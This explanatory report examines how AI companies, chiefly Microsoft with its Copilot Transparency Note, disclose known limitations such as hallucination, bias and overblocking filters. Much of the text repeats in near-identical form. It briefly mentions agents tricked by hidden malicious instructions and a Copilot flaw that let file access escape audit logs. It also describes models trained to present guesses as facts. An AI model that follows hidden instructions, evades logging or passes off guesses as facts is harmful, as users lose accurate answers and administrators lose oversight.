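# How developers disclose the known limitations of deployed generative AI products

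## What do companies publish about the limits of their AI products?

Generative AI products write text, draw pictures, produce speech or carry out office tasks in response to requests in ordinary language. The most familiar are chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. All generative AI products fail some of the time, and the companies that sell them publish documents that describe, among other things, their known limitations. A limitation here is a condition under which a product performs badly, unreliably or harmfully, and it is known if the developer has evidence of it when writing the document. Companies first disclosed limitations voluntarily, and some laws now require them to do so. These disclosures range from one line of small print under a chat window to long technical reports.

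### Why the output varies and is sometimes false

Microsoft (2025) warns in Copilot's terms of use that people who send similar prompts could get the same, similar or different responses. Responses vary because the language model that produces the text assigns a probability to every possible reply, and the product draws one reply from that distribution. The same question can therefore get different answers on different days. One correct answer is weak evidence that the next will be correct, and only repeated trials can measure how often the product is right.

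A model can give different answers to the same question, and some of them are false. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the first author's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because the birthday is in autumn. Researchers use the term "hallucination" for a false or invented statement that a model presents as fact.

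The paper traces hallucination to both stages of training. In pretraining, a developer fits the model to a very large body of text. Kalai and colleagues compare producing valid statements with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can serve as such a judge if the statements to which it gives high probability are counted as valid. They show that the model's rate of false output is at least about twice its rate of misjudgement. Birthdays are a bad case because they follow no pattern from which a model could work out the right date. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model can be expected to get at least a fifth of birthday facts wrong, even if the training text contains no errors.

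Developers could in principle fix this in the second stage, post-training, by teaching the model to say when it does not know. According to the paper, the problem persists because of how models are graded. Most tests that companies use to compare models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank. A random guess at a birthday has a one in 365 chance of earning the point, while "I don't know" has no chance. A developer who tunes a model for high scores on such tests will end up with one that presents guesses as facts.

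*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reviews two other explanations for hallucination. One is a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on every input. The other is that training on human ratings contributes to hallucination, because raters prefer replies that agree with them. The review also reports that larger models carry usable signals of their own uncertainty, at least on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. Developers can therefore reduce the rate of hallucination but cannot promise to eliminate it. They also know that some answers will be false without knowing which ones. A general warning is easy to write and always true, but a more useful one, which gives the rate of false answers for a particular kind of question, requires a lot of measurement.

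### Model, system and product

People use a model only as part of a larger system. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the software company Red Hat, compares the model to an engine and the system to the whole car, because an engine goes nowhere without a chassis, wheels and steering.

In its Transparency Note of 10 November, Microsoft (2026) describes how the consumer version of Copilot answers a prompt. The software combines the prompt with the earlier conversation and a system message containing Microsoft's standing instructions. All of this goes through classifiers, models that flag harmful content. The system then determines whether the answer needs web search results and which of several language models should write it. If it uses search results, a step Microsoft calls grounding, the reply includes links to the pages.

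A classifier can let harmful content through or block harmless content, the search can return a poor page, and the model can misreport a good one. A document about the model alone therefore leaves out much of what may go wrong for the user. Some model faults also never reach the user because another component catches them.

The product is the system a customer gets, together with its apps, subscription tiers, on-screen text and terms. The company that sells it may not have made the underlying model. Consumer Copilot runs on models from Microsoft, OpenAI and other developers, and the workplace version, Microsoft 365 Copilot, also uses Anthropic's Claude models. When a model comes from another developer, the company that describes the product is not the one that knows the most about the model.

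### The documents

The model card is the oldest of the formats. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed it in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, a paper for a January 2019 conference. They described a one- or two-page record, written by the model's developer and built around measured results, broken down by groups of people and by conditions of use. They intended it for a wide range of readers, from engineers and policymakers to people affected by a model's output.

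A system card covers the model as deployed, with its safeguards and safety tests. Meta formalized the idea, arguing that risk arises from the interaction of data, model and product. Sidhpurwala and colleagues list OpenAI and Anthropic as regular publishers of system cards. These two companies' cards are technical reports on capabilities, red teaming (attempts to make a system misbehave) and tests by outside evaluators. But the labels don't reliably indicate what a document contains. Meta's own 22 system cards mostly explain to ordinary users how Facebook and Instagram rank what they see, and Google still calls its documents model cards.

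Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, told the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, that publishing long cards was important but did not serve users or affected people. NTIA's *AI System Disclosures* (2024) records this comment and others. Mozilla thought such documents could give regulators a starting point for investigations, while the US Chamber of Commerce wanted cards that the "average person" could understand. A single document would probably struggle to serve both regulators and the general public.

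Microsoft writes about finished products in its Transparency Notes, which it says it designed to help customers understand the technology and decide how to use it. The company has begun to replace the notes with application cards, and with platform cards for the services that other developers build on. On 17 February 2026, it retired the Transparency Note for Microsoft 365 Copilot and moved the contents into an application card, which customers can pass on to their own users. For the known limitations of AI-generated content, that card refers readers to the note on Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for OpenAI's models, and to Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The full account of this one product is therefore spread across at least three documents from two companies.

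Most users will see only the disclaimer, a short warning inside the product. In Word, for example, Copilot's text appears beside a notice that AI-generated content may contain errors. Even a single line is difficult to get right. Microsoft (2025) told administrators in October that it was changing the disclaimer in Copilot Chat because some users found it too distracting and others too subtle.

Microsoft's terms of use for Copilot, in effect from 24 October 2025, state that Copilot is "for entertainment purposes only" and that customers should not rely on it for important advice. Company lawyers write such terms with liability in mind. ITPro's *Microsoft plans tweaks to Copilot terms claiming chatbot is for entertainment purposes* reports that, after the sentence drew ridicule online, Microsoft confirmed it would change the terms. The article also traces similar wording back to 2023.

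Help pages are longer than the disclaimer but shorter than the long documents. Developers write some of them, and organisations that supply the product to their own people write others. Ohio State University's *Copilot Chat FAQs* explain hallucination in a few sentences, tell staff to "Use but Verify", and link to Microsoft's Transparency Note for the limitations. Companies also describe limits in the risk factors of share prospectuses, which are written for investors, and in the transparency reports that California's law SB 53 requires of the largest developers.

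### A specimen: the Copilot Transparency Note

The consumer Copilot note of 10 November 2026 is a good example because it covers a product for the general public and presents its limitations as a list of ten entries. Microsoft mixes four kinds of statement in the list: a general warning, a concrete example of the failure, a mitigation (something the company has done to reduce the risk) and advice to the user. The table separates them.

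| Entry | General warning | Concrete example | Mitigation | Advice to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information reliability | Copilot may invent plausible falsehoods or misrepresent good web sources | None | Web grounding, on-screen reminders | Double-check facts before acting |
| Inappropriate or offensive content | Harmful text, images or audio may appear | Hate symbols in a generated image | Classifiers, fine-tuned models, system messages | None |
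| Not a replacement for professional help | Copilot may seem empathetic but is no substitute | None | None | Seek help for depression, thoughts of suicide and similar troubles |
| Age appropriateness | Protections for teenagers may miss harmful replies | None | Extra protections by default in certain chat experiences | Adults should weigh restricting access; teenagers should talk to a trusted adult |
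| Stereotyping | Copilot could reinforce stereotypes | "He is a nurse", put into Turkish and back, becomes "She is a nurse" | Classifiers, fine-tuned models, system messages | None |
| Over- and underrepresentation | Some groups may appear too often, too seldom or not at all | A filter that treats the word "gay" as harmful suppresses legitimate content | As above, plus automatic additions to image prompts | None |
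| Multilingual performance | Quality varies by language; English was best at release | None | Investment, newer models | None |
| Audio | Noise, accent and vocabulary may affect the response | None | None | None |
| Internet connection | Copilot depends on one | None | None | None |
| Agents | Agents may misread instructions or fall for hidden malicious ones | None | Blocks on certain uses | Watch results closely; take care where actions are irreversible |

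Every entry in Microsoft's list has a warning, but only three give an example of the failure, and all three concern bias or offence. The first entry, on information reliability, covers hallucination but gives no example of a false answer. A case like the three birthdays would take one line and would show a newcomer that the wrong answer looks exactly like a right one.

The examples that do appear are useful. A reader can type the sentence about the nurse into Copilot and check the response. The example about the word "gay" is also fairly candid, since it describes a fault in a safeguard. But Microsoft describes nearly everything in conditional terms, saying that Copilot "might" return the stereotype or "could potentially" fabricate. This wording doesn't show whether the company's testers saw today's Copilot do these things or someone thought a system of this type plausibly could. Strictly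 speaking, only behavior that the testers saw would be a known limitation.

The entries offer little advice about limitations that users can do something about. The audio entry lists background noise and accents as possible causes of trouble but gives no advice, such as checking the transcript. Four entries contain advice, and two of those are about wellbeing and age.

### What the note leaves out

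The note contains no error rates. Its only figures are the 30-day period within which Microsoft deletes images uploaded to Copilot Vision and the US crisis line number, 988. It does not report how often answers are false, how often a citation fails to support the sentence above it, how much worse Copilot performs in Turkish than in English, or how often the classifiers miss what they are meant to detect.

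Microsoft does measure some of this. In the same note, it describes how it collects conversations that target particular risks, has language models or trained annotators score the replies, and updates these evaluation pipelines when the product changes. One of the risks it names is ungrounded content, meaning statements without support in the source material, so the company must have some figure for how often Copilot produces such content in these tests. A published figure would need a date and an explanation, because a change of model can make it outdated and because Microsoft builds many of the test conversations to provoke failure, so the rate in ordinary use will be different. I don't think these limitations justify publishing no figure at all.

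## What do companies publish about the limits of their AI products?

Generative AI products are programs that write text, draw pictures, produce speech or carry out office tasks when a person asks in ordinary language. The most familiar are chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. All of these products sometimes fail, and the companies that sell them publish documents that describe, among other things, where they fail. A limitation here is a condition under which a product performs badly, unreliably or harmfully. A known limitation is one for which the developer has evidence when it writes the document. Companies began disclosing limitations voluntarily, and some laws now require it. The disclosures range from one line of small print under a chat window to long technical reports.

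### Why the output varies and is sometimes false

The product's text comes from a language model, which assigns a probability to every possible reply. The product draws a reply from that distribution, so the same question can bring different answers on different days. Microsoft (2025) warns in Copilot's terms of use that people who send similar prompts could get the same, similar or different responses. One correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the next will be correct, and measuring how often the product answers correctly requires repeated trials.

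A model can give different answers to the same question, and some of them are false. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because the birthday is in autumn. Researchers use the term "hallucination" for a false or invented statement that a model presents as fact.

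Kalai and colleagues trace hallucination to both stages of training. For pretraining, in which a developer fits the model to a very large body of text, they compare producing valid statements with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can be used as a judge by counting the statements to which it gives high probability as valid. They show that the rate of false output is at least about twice the rate of misjudgement. Birthdays are especially difficult because they follow no pattern from which a model could work out the right date. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, one should expect false output on at least a fifth of birthday facts, even if the training text contains no errors.

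Developers could in principle fix this in the second stage, post-training, by teaching the model to say that it does not know. The paper argues that the problem persists because of how models are graded. Most tests that companies use to compare models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while "I don't know" has none. A developer who tunes a model for high scores on such tests will end up with one that guesses when it does not know the answer.

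*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reviews two further accounts of why models hallucinate. One is a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on every input. The other attributes hallucination to training on human ratings, since raters prefer replies that agree with them. The review also reports that larger models carry usable signals of their own uncertainty, at least on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. A developer can thus reduce the rate of hallucination but cannot promise zero. The limitation is awkward to write up because the developer knows that some answers will be false but not which ones. A general warning is easy to write and always true, but a useful one would state how often the product gives false answers to a particular kind of question, which takes a good deal of measurement.

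### Model, system and product

People use an AI model only as part of a larger system. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the software company Red Hat, compares the model to an engine and the system to the whole car, because an engine goes nowhere without a chassis, wheels and steering.

In its Transparency Note dated 10 November, Microsoft (2026) describes how the consumer version of Copilot responds to prompts. The software combines a typed prompt with the earlier conversation and a system message containing Microsoft's standing instructions. All of this goes through classifiers, which are models that flag harmful content. The system then determines whether the answer needs web search results and which of several language models should write it. If it uses search results, which Microsoft calls grounding, a text reply includes links to the pages.

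A classifier can let harmful content through or block harmless content, the search can return a poor page, and the model can misreport a good one. A document about the model alone therefore leaves out much of what may go wrong for the user. Some of the model's faults also never reach the user, because another component catches them.

The product is what a customer gets, which includes the system, its apps, subscription tiers, on-screen text and terms. The company that sells it may not have made the underlying model. Consumer Copilot runs on models from Microsoft, OpenAI and other developers, and the workplace version, Microsoft 365 Copilot, also uses Anthropic's Claude models. In these cases, the company that describes the product may not be the one that knows most about the model.

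### The documents

The model card is the oldest of these formats. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), written for a January 2019 conference, proposed it as a one- to two-page record built around measured results, broken down by groups of people and conditions of use. The model's developer writes the card, which is intended for readers ranging from engineers and policymakers to people affected by the model's output.

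A system card covers the model as deployed, with its safeguards and safety tests, but a document's label is a poor guide to its contents. Meta formalized the idea, arguing that risk arises from the interaction of data, model and product. Sidhpurwala and colleagues list OpenAI and Anthropic as publishers of system cards. These two companies' cards are technical reports on capabilities, red teaming (attempts to make a system misbehave) and, in OpenAI's case, tests by outside evaluators. Meta's own 22 cards mostly explain to ordinary users how Facebook and Instagram rank what they see. Google still uses the name "model card".

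Some critics also object to the length of these cards. In *AI System Disclosures* (2024), the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, records a comment from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, that publishing long cards was important but did not serve users or affected people. NTIA also records that Mozilla thought such documents could give regulators a starting point for investigations, while the US Chamber of Commerce wanted cards that the "average person" could understand. A single document seems unlikely to meet the needs of both regulators and the general public.

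Microsoft writes about finished products in its Transparency Notes, which it says are meant to help customers understand the technology and decide how to use it. It has begun to replace the notes with application cards, and it writes platform cards for the services that other developers build on. Microsoft retired the Transparency Note for Microsoft 365 Copilot on 17 February 2026 and moved its contents into an application card, which customers can pass on to their own users. For the known limitations of AI-generated content, that card refers readers to the note on Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for OpenAI's models, and to Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a full account of the product takes at least three documents from two companies.

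Many users will see only the disclaimer, a short warning inside the product. In Word, for example, a notice that AI-generated content may contain errors appears beside the text Copilot has written. In October 2025, Microsoft told administrators that it was changing the disclaimer in Copilot Chat because some users had found it too distracting and others too subtle (Microsoft, 2025).

The Copilot terms of use, a contract in effect from 24 October 2025, contain a blunter warning that Copilot is "for entertainment purposes only" and that customers should not rely on it for important advice. ITPro's *Microsoft plans tweaks to Copilot terms claiming chatbot is for entertainment purposes* reports that the wording caused some bemusement online and that Microsoft confirmed it would change the terms. The article also traces similar wording back to 2023.

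Help pages give more detail than the disclaimer but less than the long documents. Developers write some of them, and organisations that supply the product to their own people write others. Ohio State University's *Copilot Chat FAQs* explain hallucination in a few sentences, recommend a "Use but Verify" approach, and link to Microsoft's Transparency Note for the limitations. Developers also describe limits to investors in the risk factors of a share prospectus. California's law SB 53 requires transparency reports, which also include statements about limits, when a developer deploys a frontier model (one of the most capable general models).

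### A specimen: the Copilot Transparency Note

Microsoft's consumer Copilot note of 10 November 2026 is a good example because it covers a product for the general public and lists ten limitations. The entries mix four kinds of statement, which the table separates: a general warning, an example of the failure, a mitigation (something the company has done to reduce the risk) and advice to the user.

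| Entry | General warning | Concrete example | Mitigation | Advice to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information reliability | Copilot may invent plausible falsehoods or misrepresent good web sources | None | Web grounding, on-screen reminders | Double-check facts before acting |
| Inappropriate or offensive content | Harmful text, images or audio may appear | Hate symbols in a generated image | Classifiers, fine-tuned models, system messages | None |
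| Not a replacement for professional help | Copilot may seem empathetic but is no substitute | None | None | Seek help for depression, thoughts of suicide and similar troubles |
| Age appropriateness | Protections for teenagers may miss harmful replies | None | Extra protections by default in certain chat experiences | Adults should consider restricting access; teenagers should talk to a trusted adult |
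| Stereotyping | Copilot could reinforce stereotypes | "He is a nurse", put into Turkish and back, becomes "She is a nurse" | Classifiers, fine-tuned models, system messages | None |
| Over- and underrepresentation | Some groups may appear too often, too seldom or not at all | A filter that treats the word "gay" as harmful suppresses legitimate content | As above, plus prompt enrichment in the image tool Designer | None |
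| Multilingual performance | Quality varies by language; English was best at release | None | Investment, newer models | None |
| Audio | Noise, accent and vocabulary may affect the response | None | None | None |
| Internet connection | Copilot depends on one | None | None | None |
| Agents | Agents may misread instructions or fall for hidden malicious ones | None | Blocks on certain uses | Watch results closely; take care where actions are irreversible |

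Every entry in Microsoft's list has a warning, but only three include an example of the failure, and all three concern bias or offence. The first entry, on information reliability, covers hallucination but has no example of a false answer. A one-line example like the three birthdays would show a newcomer that a wrong answer can look exactly like a right one.

Microsoft's examples are useful. A reader can type the sentence about the nurse into Copilot and check the response. The example about the word "gay" is also fairly candid, because it describes a fault in a safeguard. But Microsoft presents nearly every limitation as a possibility, saying that Copilot "might" return the stereotype or "could potentially" fabricate. Readers can't tell from this wording whether the company's testers saw the current Copilot do these things or someone just thought a system of this type plausibly could. Only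 behavior that testers observed is a known limitation in the strict sense.

Four entries contain advice, and two of those are about wellbeing and age. The audio entry lists background noise and accents as possible causes of trouble but offers no advice, such as checking that Copilot recognized the speech correctly.

### What the note leaves out

The note contains no error rates. The only figures in its text are the 30 days within which Microsoft deletes images uploaded to Copilot Vision and 988, the US crisis line number. It has no data on how often an answer is false, how often a citation fails to support the sentence above it, how much worse Copilot performs in Turkish than in English, or how often the classifiers miss what they should catch.

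In the same note, Microsoft says it collects conversations that target particular risks, has trained annotators or language models score the replies, and updates the evaluations when the product changes. One of the risks it names is ungrounded content, meaning statements that the source material doesn't support, so the company presumably has a figure for how often Copilot fails Microsoft's grounding test. Microsoft designs some of the test conversations to provoke failure, so the rate in ordinary use will be different, and a change of model can make the figure outdated. Publishing the figure with an explanation and a date would address these problems better than leaving it out.

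Microsoft says accuracy is the wrong measure of Copilot's performance. Because two users may disagree about how useful the same output is, the company defines performance as the application performing "as users expect". This is sensible for a poem or a party invitation, but not for a question with a right answer. A user who expects a true answer and gets a convincing false one has no sign that it is wrong, so Copilot can meet this definition of good performance while misleading them.

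Microsoft defines performance more specifically for some other products. *Frequently asked questions about Responsible AI for Copilot in Viva Pulse*, which covers a feature that summarises staff surveys, names precision and recall as measures. These are roughly the share of the output that is correct and the share of what should be in the output that is there. The *Application card* for Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and schedules meetings, ties performance to whether the agent completes the requested actions and whether the result fits the user's intent. The tests include whether a message goes to the correct recipient. The card's evaluations section gives no scores, but the card does specify that a file may not exceed 200 MB and that Cowork cannot delete files in OneDrive, Microsoft's online storage. Microsoft seems to give exact figures for limits that its engineers set and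 to describe the ones it has to measure only in words.

The consumer note also has no entry on the accuracy of medical answers. Its closest entry, on professional help, is about mental health. Yet health is the most common subject of Copilot queries on mobile phones, and nearly one in five health conversations involve someone assessing personal symptoms, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026). Microsoft does give a medical warning in the application card for Microsoft 365 Copilot, which is used by office workers: using the product to diagnose patients or prescribe medication could cause significant harm.

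### What changed between August and November

Microsoft's (2026) list of limitations had nine entries in the version published on 18 August, twelve weeks before the November version. Stereotyping came first and information reliability fourth. In November, Microsoft put reliability first and moved professional help from seventh to third. It kept all nine limitations and added an entry on age appropriateness, along with guidance for teenagers and the adults responsible for them. Neither version includes an error rate.

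Moving the reliability entry higher helps most readers, who are more likely to encounter a false answer than a hate symbol. But the entry's wording is identical in both versions, so readers learn nothing new about how Copilot fails.

Microsoft made a smaller edit to what the note says about conversations on suicide and self-harm. In August it wrote that Copilot does not provide counselling and that "its role is limited to detection and referral". In November it kept the statement about counselling, dropped the words about the limited role, and added advice to seek professional help. Both versions otherwise describe the same behaviour, in which the system breaks off the conversation and shows crisis resources when classifiers detect signs of a crisis. The note gives no reason for the edit, which could reflect a change in the product, legal caution or a preference for plainer English. It also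 has no list of changes, so readers need a copy of the old version to find out what Microsoft altered. Copilot's terms of use, by contrast, open with a summary of changes and a link to past versions.

### Withheld or unknown

NTIA ran into the same difficulty on a larger scale when it compared documents from several developers in March 2024. Meta had listed the percentage of training data from each source for its first LLaMA model, but for LLaMA 2 it described only a new mix of publicly available data. OpenAI declined to disclose GPT-4's size or training method. Google published a model card with known limitations for PaLM 2, the model behind its chatbot Bard, but nothing similar for Bard itself. NTIA acknowledged that differences between the systems might justify some of this variation. However, it complained that readers cannot check because the documents follow no common standard, which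 makes it difficult to "distinguish obfuscation from unknowns".

In its Copilot note, Microsoft describes tests for ungrounded content but gives no rate, so it appears to have chosen not to publish one. It also appears to have withheld figures on performance in different languages, since it could hardly say that newer models have improved without comparing them. The note mentions no measurements for accents or medical answers, so readers cannot tell whether Microsoft lacks those figures or has withheld them.

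## How does a company decide which limitations to disclose?

A limitation appears in a public document only if someone at the company finds it, thinks it is worth mentioning, and gets the text approved. Microsoft describes much of this process in the 2026 edition of its Responsible AI Transparency Report, which covers its reviews of new AI products and features from July 2025 to June 2026.

### From a finding to a published sentence

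Microsoft divides the work into six stages. It takes the first four (govern, map, measure and manage) from a risk framework by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, and adds release and post-release.

Microsoft governs AI through the rules in its Responsible AI Standard, which cover models, platforms and applications, with further requirements for special cases such as agents. At the mapping stage, a product team lists what could go wrong with its product, using a central catalogue of dozens of risks. The team then measures those risks. Central teams run further tests on high-impact products, and Microsoft's red team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025.

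At the managing stage, the team can reduce a risk with a safeguard such as a classifier, or tell users about it. Microsoft treats both as mitigation. The people who write about a limitation are therefore often describing it while engineers are changing it.

The limitations that a company needs to disclose can change during testing, as they did with MAI-Image-1, an image generator that Microsoft launched in autumn 2025. Testers first ran the model without filters, and it produced some harmful images, especially in response to prompts written to get around its training. They then switched on the filters and tested again, first with their own hostile prompts and then with a public benchmark. In a final review of child safety, they found that the model could draw children when nobody had asked for them, for example in response to "people jumping on a trampoline". The team made the filter more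 sensitive, but it then also blocked some harmless images. After this change, users were more likely to notice refusals of innocent requests than unrequested children. A disclosure based on the first test report would therefore have described the wrong problem. Microsoft doesn't say how often either the refusals or the unrequested children occurred.

Reviewers check the results at the release stage. Microsoft sends a product to its Sensitive Uses team if foreseeable use or misuse could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. The team handled more than 450 such cases in the twelve months, out of just over 1,900 since 2019. More than 30% involved agents or similar autonomous features, and nearly 30% involved systems built for particular customers.

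Microsoft also counts nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features over the same period, or about ten per working day. Employees answer a few factual questions about a planned release, and software then directs them to the requirements for that release's level of risk. It is hard to tell how closely anyone looked at a typical case. Microsoft writes in one place that it "conducted" these reviews and in another that employees submitted the cases "to receive guidance", which could mean much less scrutiny.

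Between January 2026 and the report's publication, Microsoft published 20 application and platform cards, so most of the 2,500 reviews did not lead to a new card. That is not evidence of concealment, because one card can cover many features and other documents cover some products.

Microsoft's account of Copilot Cowork shows how much detail from a review a company can leave out of its application card. Cowork needed a Sensitive Use review because it acts on a user's behalf. The reviewers worried about harmful content, inaccuracy, users who try to get around the safeguards, and malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads. The product team built its own tests for these risks, and Microsoft summarises the results as "a higher degree of resistance", without saying higher than what. It released Cowork to a limited group in late March 2026 and to customers generally in June. The results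 were good enough to support a release, but the card only describes the tests and gives no scores.

Some limitations come to light after release. Microsoft's security response centre received over 11,000 submissions in 2025 and escalated more than 600 to full AI safety or security cases. It sorts reports using a severity scale called the Bug Bar. Microsoft classed about 40% of the cases as "not a vulnerability", "not a safety harm", or a problem that staff could not reproduce. This sorting suits a security team, which has to decide what to repair first, but it is less suited to finding limitations to publish, because a wrong answer about a train time can matter to a traveller without being a vulnerability.

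### Who approves the wording?

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, are in charge of the programme. They lead a Responsible AI Council that holds quarterly oversight meetings. The Office of Responsible AI advises on sensitive cases. A group from policy, legal and engineering periodically reviews model cards and summaries of training data to keep them compliant with the law. In the Cowork case, Microsoft says the product team published the card.

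It does not explain who approves the list of limitations, whether a lawyer can remove an entry, or who decides when a tester and a product manager disagree. It also does not report how many of the nearly 2,500 cases ended in a delayed or cancelled release, a figure that would help readers judge how much power the reviewers have.

Microsoft probably has internal records that would answer some of these questions. Its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes a new internal tool that gathers the requirements of the company's Standard in one place to support documentation. When Microsoft deploys another company's application, its rules require teams to enter known limitations in an internal registry and to document the remaining risk and their reasons for going ahead. If Microsoft keeps similar records for its own products, comparing them with the public cards would show which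 known limitations it left out.

A company can also disclose a limitation by advising against a particular use. Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* submission defines "unsupported uses" as foreseeable uses that the company did not design or evaluate the system for, or that it recommends customers avoid. Product teams consider these uses during an impact assessment. One example is the warning against using Microsoft 365 Copilot to diagnose patients. Such advice is easy to follow, but a customer can't tell whether Microsoft tested the use and got bad results or never tested it.

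### When other developers publish, and what they include

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews some of the company's test results. The system card for o3 and o4-mini reports that the group decided neither model reached OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. These tests measure severe dangers. A model can stay below all three thresholds and still invent court cases, so the group's decision does not settle which everyday failures the card should disclose.

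OpenAI also gives some models more space than others. The *GPT-5 System Card* concentrates on two main models and puts evaluations of the rest in an appendix. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI published an *Update to GPT-5 System Card* on 11 December 2025, the day it introduced the model. The update describes the model's safety measures as largely the same as those in two earlier cards. Referring to earlier cards saves OpenAI work, but a new reader needs all three documents.

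Google has said that it uses a general map of risks to work out which ones matter for a given launch. Its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) says that the company's model cards give essential information, including known limitations, mitigations and safety performance. Google promised to publish a detailed technical report once per model family, after the family became generally available, and separate reports on dangerous capabilities. People could therefore use a preview model before Google published its fullest account of it.

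Anthropic publishes system cards alongside its models. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises*, a newsletter article from spring 2025, contrasted Google with Anthropic, OpenAI and "even Meta" in this practice. But OpenAI launched Deep Research that year without a system card and published one weeks later, as Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*.

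### What the writers say about the work

Few researchers have asked the people who write these documents how they do it. For *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* (2022), Heger, Marquis and colleagues interviewed 14 practitioners at one large technology company and had them answer a standard set of questions about their own datasets. The participants had trouble working out what a reader unfamiliar with the data would need to know. They wanted documentation to fit into the tools they already used and to be automated as much as possible. They also did not connect the questions with responsible AI, although that was the reason for asking them. The sample is small and comes from one company, and a dataset is easier to describe than a chatbot that millions of people use for different purposes. Still, the difficulty of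 picturing the reader could explain why lists of limitations like Copilot's contain more general warnings than examples.

Ali, Christin and colleagues studied incentives in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies*, a 2023 paper based on interviews with about 25 people who worked on AI ethics. Their interviewees struggled to get attention in organisations built around product launches. Companies rewarded what they could measure, which put ethics work at a disadvantage, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships the work depended on. Not all of these people wrote documentation, but a writer who needs a test result from another team shortly before a launch is likely to face the same problems. Without that result, the writer may state only that the product "might" fail.

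More recently, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, supported by Microsoft, surveyed AI developers, users and policymakers about their experience of transparency and tested drafts of a playbook with study groups. Microsoft says it used the findings in its own documentation, but it does not report how many people were surveyed or what the developers told the researchers. Neither the 2022 nor the 2023 study measured how often lawyers soften or delete a limitation. The lawyers in Microsoft's review group could do this, but their effect on the text is unknown.

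### Criteria for disclosure

None of these companies has published a formula for choosing which limitations to disclose, but some of their criteria appear in international pledges and in Microsoft's case studies.

The most obvious criterion is severity. At the White House in July 2023, Google and other companies promised to publish reports on their most powerful new models. According to the text quoted by Nolan and Kahn, these reports should include "significant limitations in performance" that bear on how people should use the model. Each company decides what counts as "significant", and a limitation that matters to a customer may not matter to an investor.

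A failure's frequency is hard to judge. For MAI-Image-2, the successor to the image generator above, Microsoft staff reviewed more than 2,000 generated images by hand. They found only a few that were potentially harmful, with no pattern to them, and rated the risk as low. That rating was reasonable for a sample of this size, but the number of users also matters. Microsoft says people ask its consumer products over 50 million health questions a day. A review of 2,000 replies would almost certainly miss a failure that affected one answer in a million, yet that failure would happen about 50 times a day.

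The strength of the evidence determines whether a limitation counts as known. A single bad answer may never recur, because the output varies. Microsoft's researchers have also found that common red-teaming measures, and using one AI system to grade another, can lead to unreliable conclusions about safety. A cautious company could reasonably wait for better evidence before publishing a failure rate. In the meantime, it could describe the failure and label the evidence as weak.

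Some limitations are worth disclosing because users can do something about them. While developing Copilot Health, Microsoft's team worried that people leave out important details. Someone who asks about calf pain may not mention a recent long-haul flight, which could point to a more serious cause. The team designed the product to ask follow-up questions. Users who know about the problem can also volunteer the information, so a brief disclosure is useful even when the follow-up questions work well.

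Disclosure can also help attackers. Under the White House text, companies should publish results on dangerous capabilities only to the extent that doing so is responsible. One solution is to fix a flaw before disclosing it, as Microsoft did with Copilot. Outside researchers found that attackers could use Copilot to open files without leaving an entry in the audit log, which administrators rely on to see who opened what. Microsoft searched more than 90 million security logs, found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, repaired it, and described it in the report. Delay is harder to justify when no one knows how to fix the problem, as with hidden instructions that trick an agent, because customers have to take precautions in the meantime.

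The last criterion is commercial secrecy. Under the pledge that companies signed at the Seoul summit in May 2024, they could withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree "disproportionate to the societal benefit". They agreed to share more detailed information with their home governments instead. A company must therefore weigh its own interest against the public's, and no outsider sees how it does so. A secrecy claim is fairly convincing for training methods but much less so for an error rate, which a competitor can measure by using the product.

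### An example: outdated voting information

Suppose a company's testers find that its chatbot sometimes gives last year's deadline for registering to vote. The table applies the six criteria to this case.

| Criterion | Outdated voting information | Does it favour disclosure? |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | A person may miss the deadline and lose the chance to vote in that election | Yes |
| Frequency | Rare among all conversations, but concentrated in the weeks before an election | Yes, if the company counts only questions about voting |
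| Strength of evidence | Election offices publish the correct dates, so testers can check each answer | Yes, after repeated trials in several places |
| Ability to act | The user can check the date with the election office in a minute | Yes, strongly |
| Use by attackers | A general warning gives them little; a list of the websites the chatbot trusts could help someone plant false dates | Yes, without that list |
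| Trade secrets | The method for ranking web pages may be secret, but the error rate does not reveal it | Yes |

The company could still wrongly decide against disclosure if it measures the failure rate across all conversations. If one conversation in 10,000 is about voting dates and a tenth of those answers are outdated, the failure affects one conversation in 100,000, which looks negligible. But a person who asks about a voting date has a one in ten chance of getting a wrong answer.

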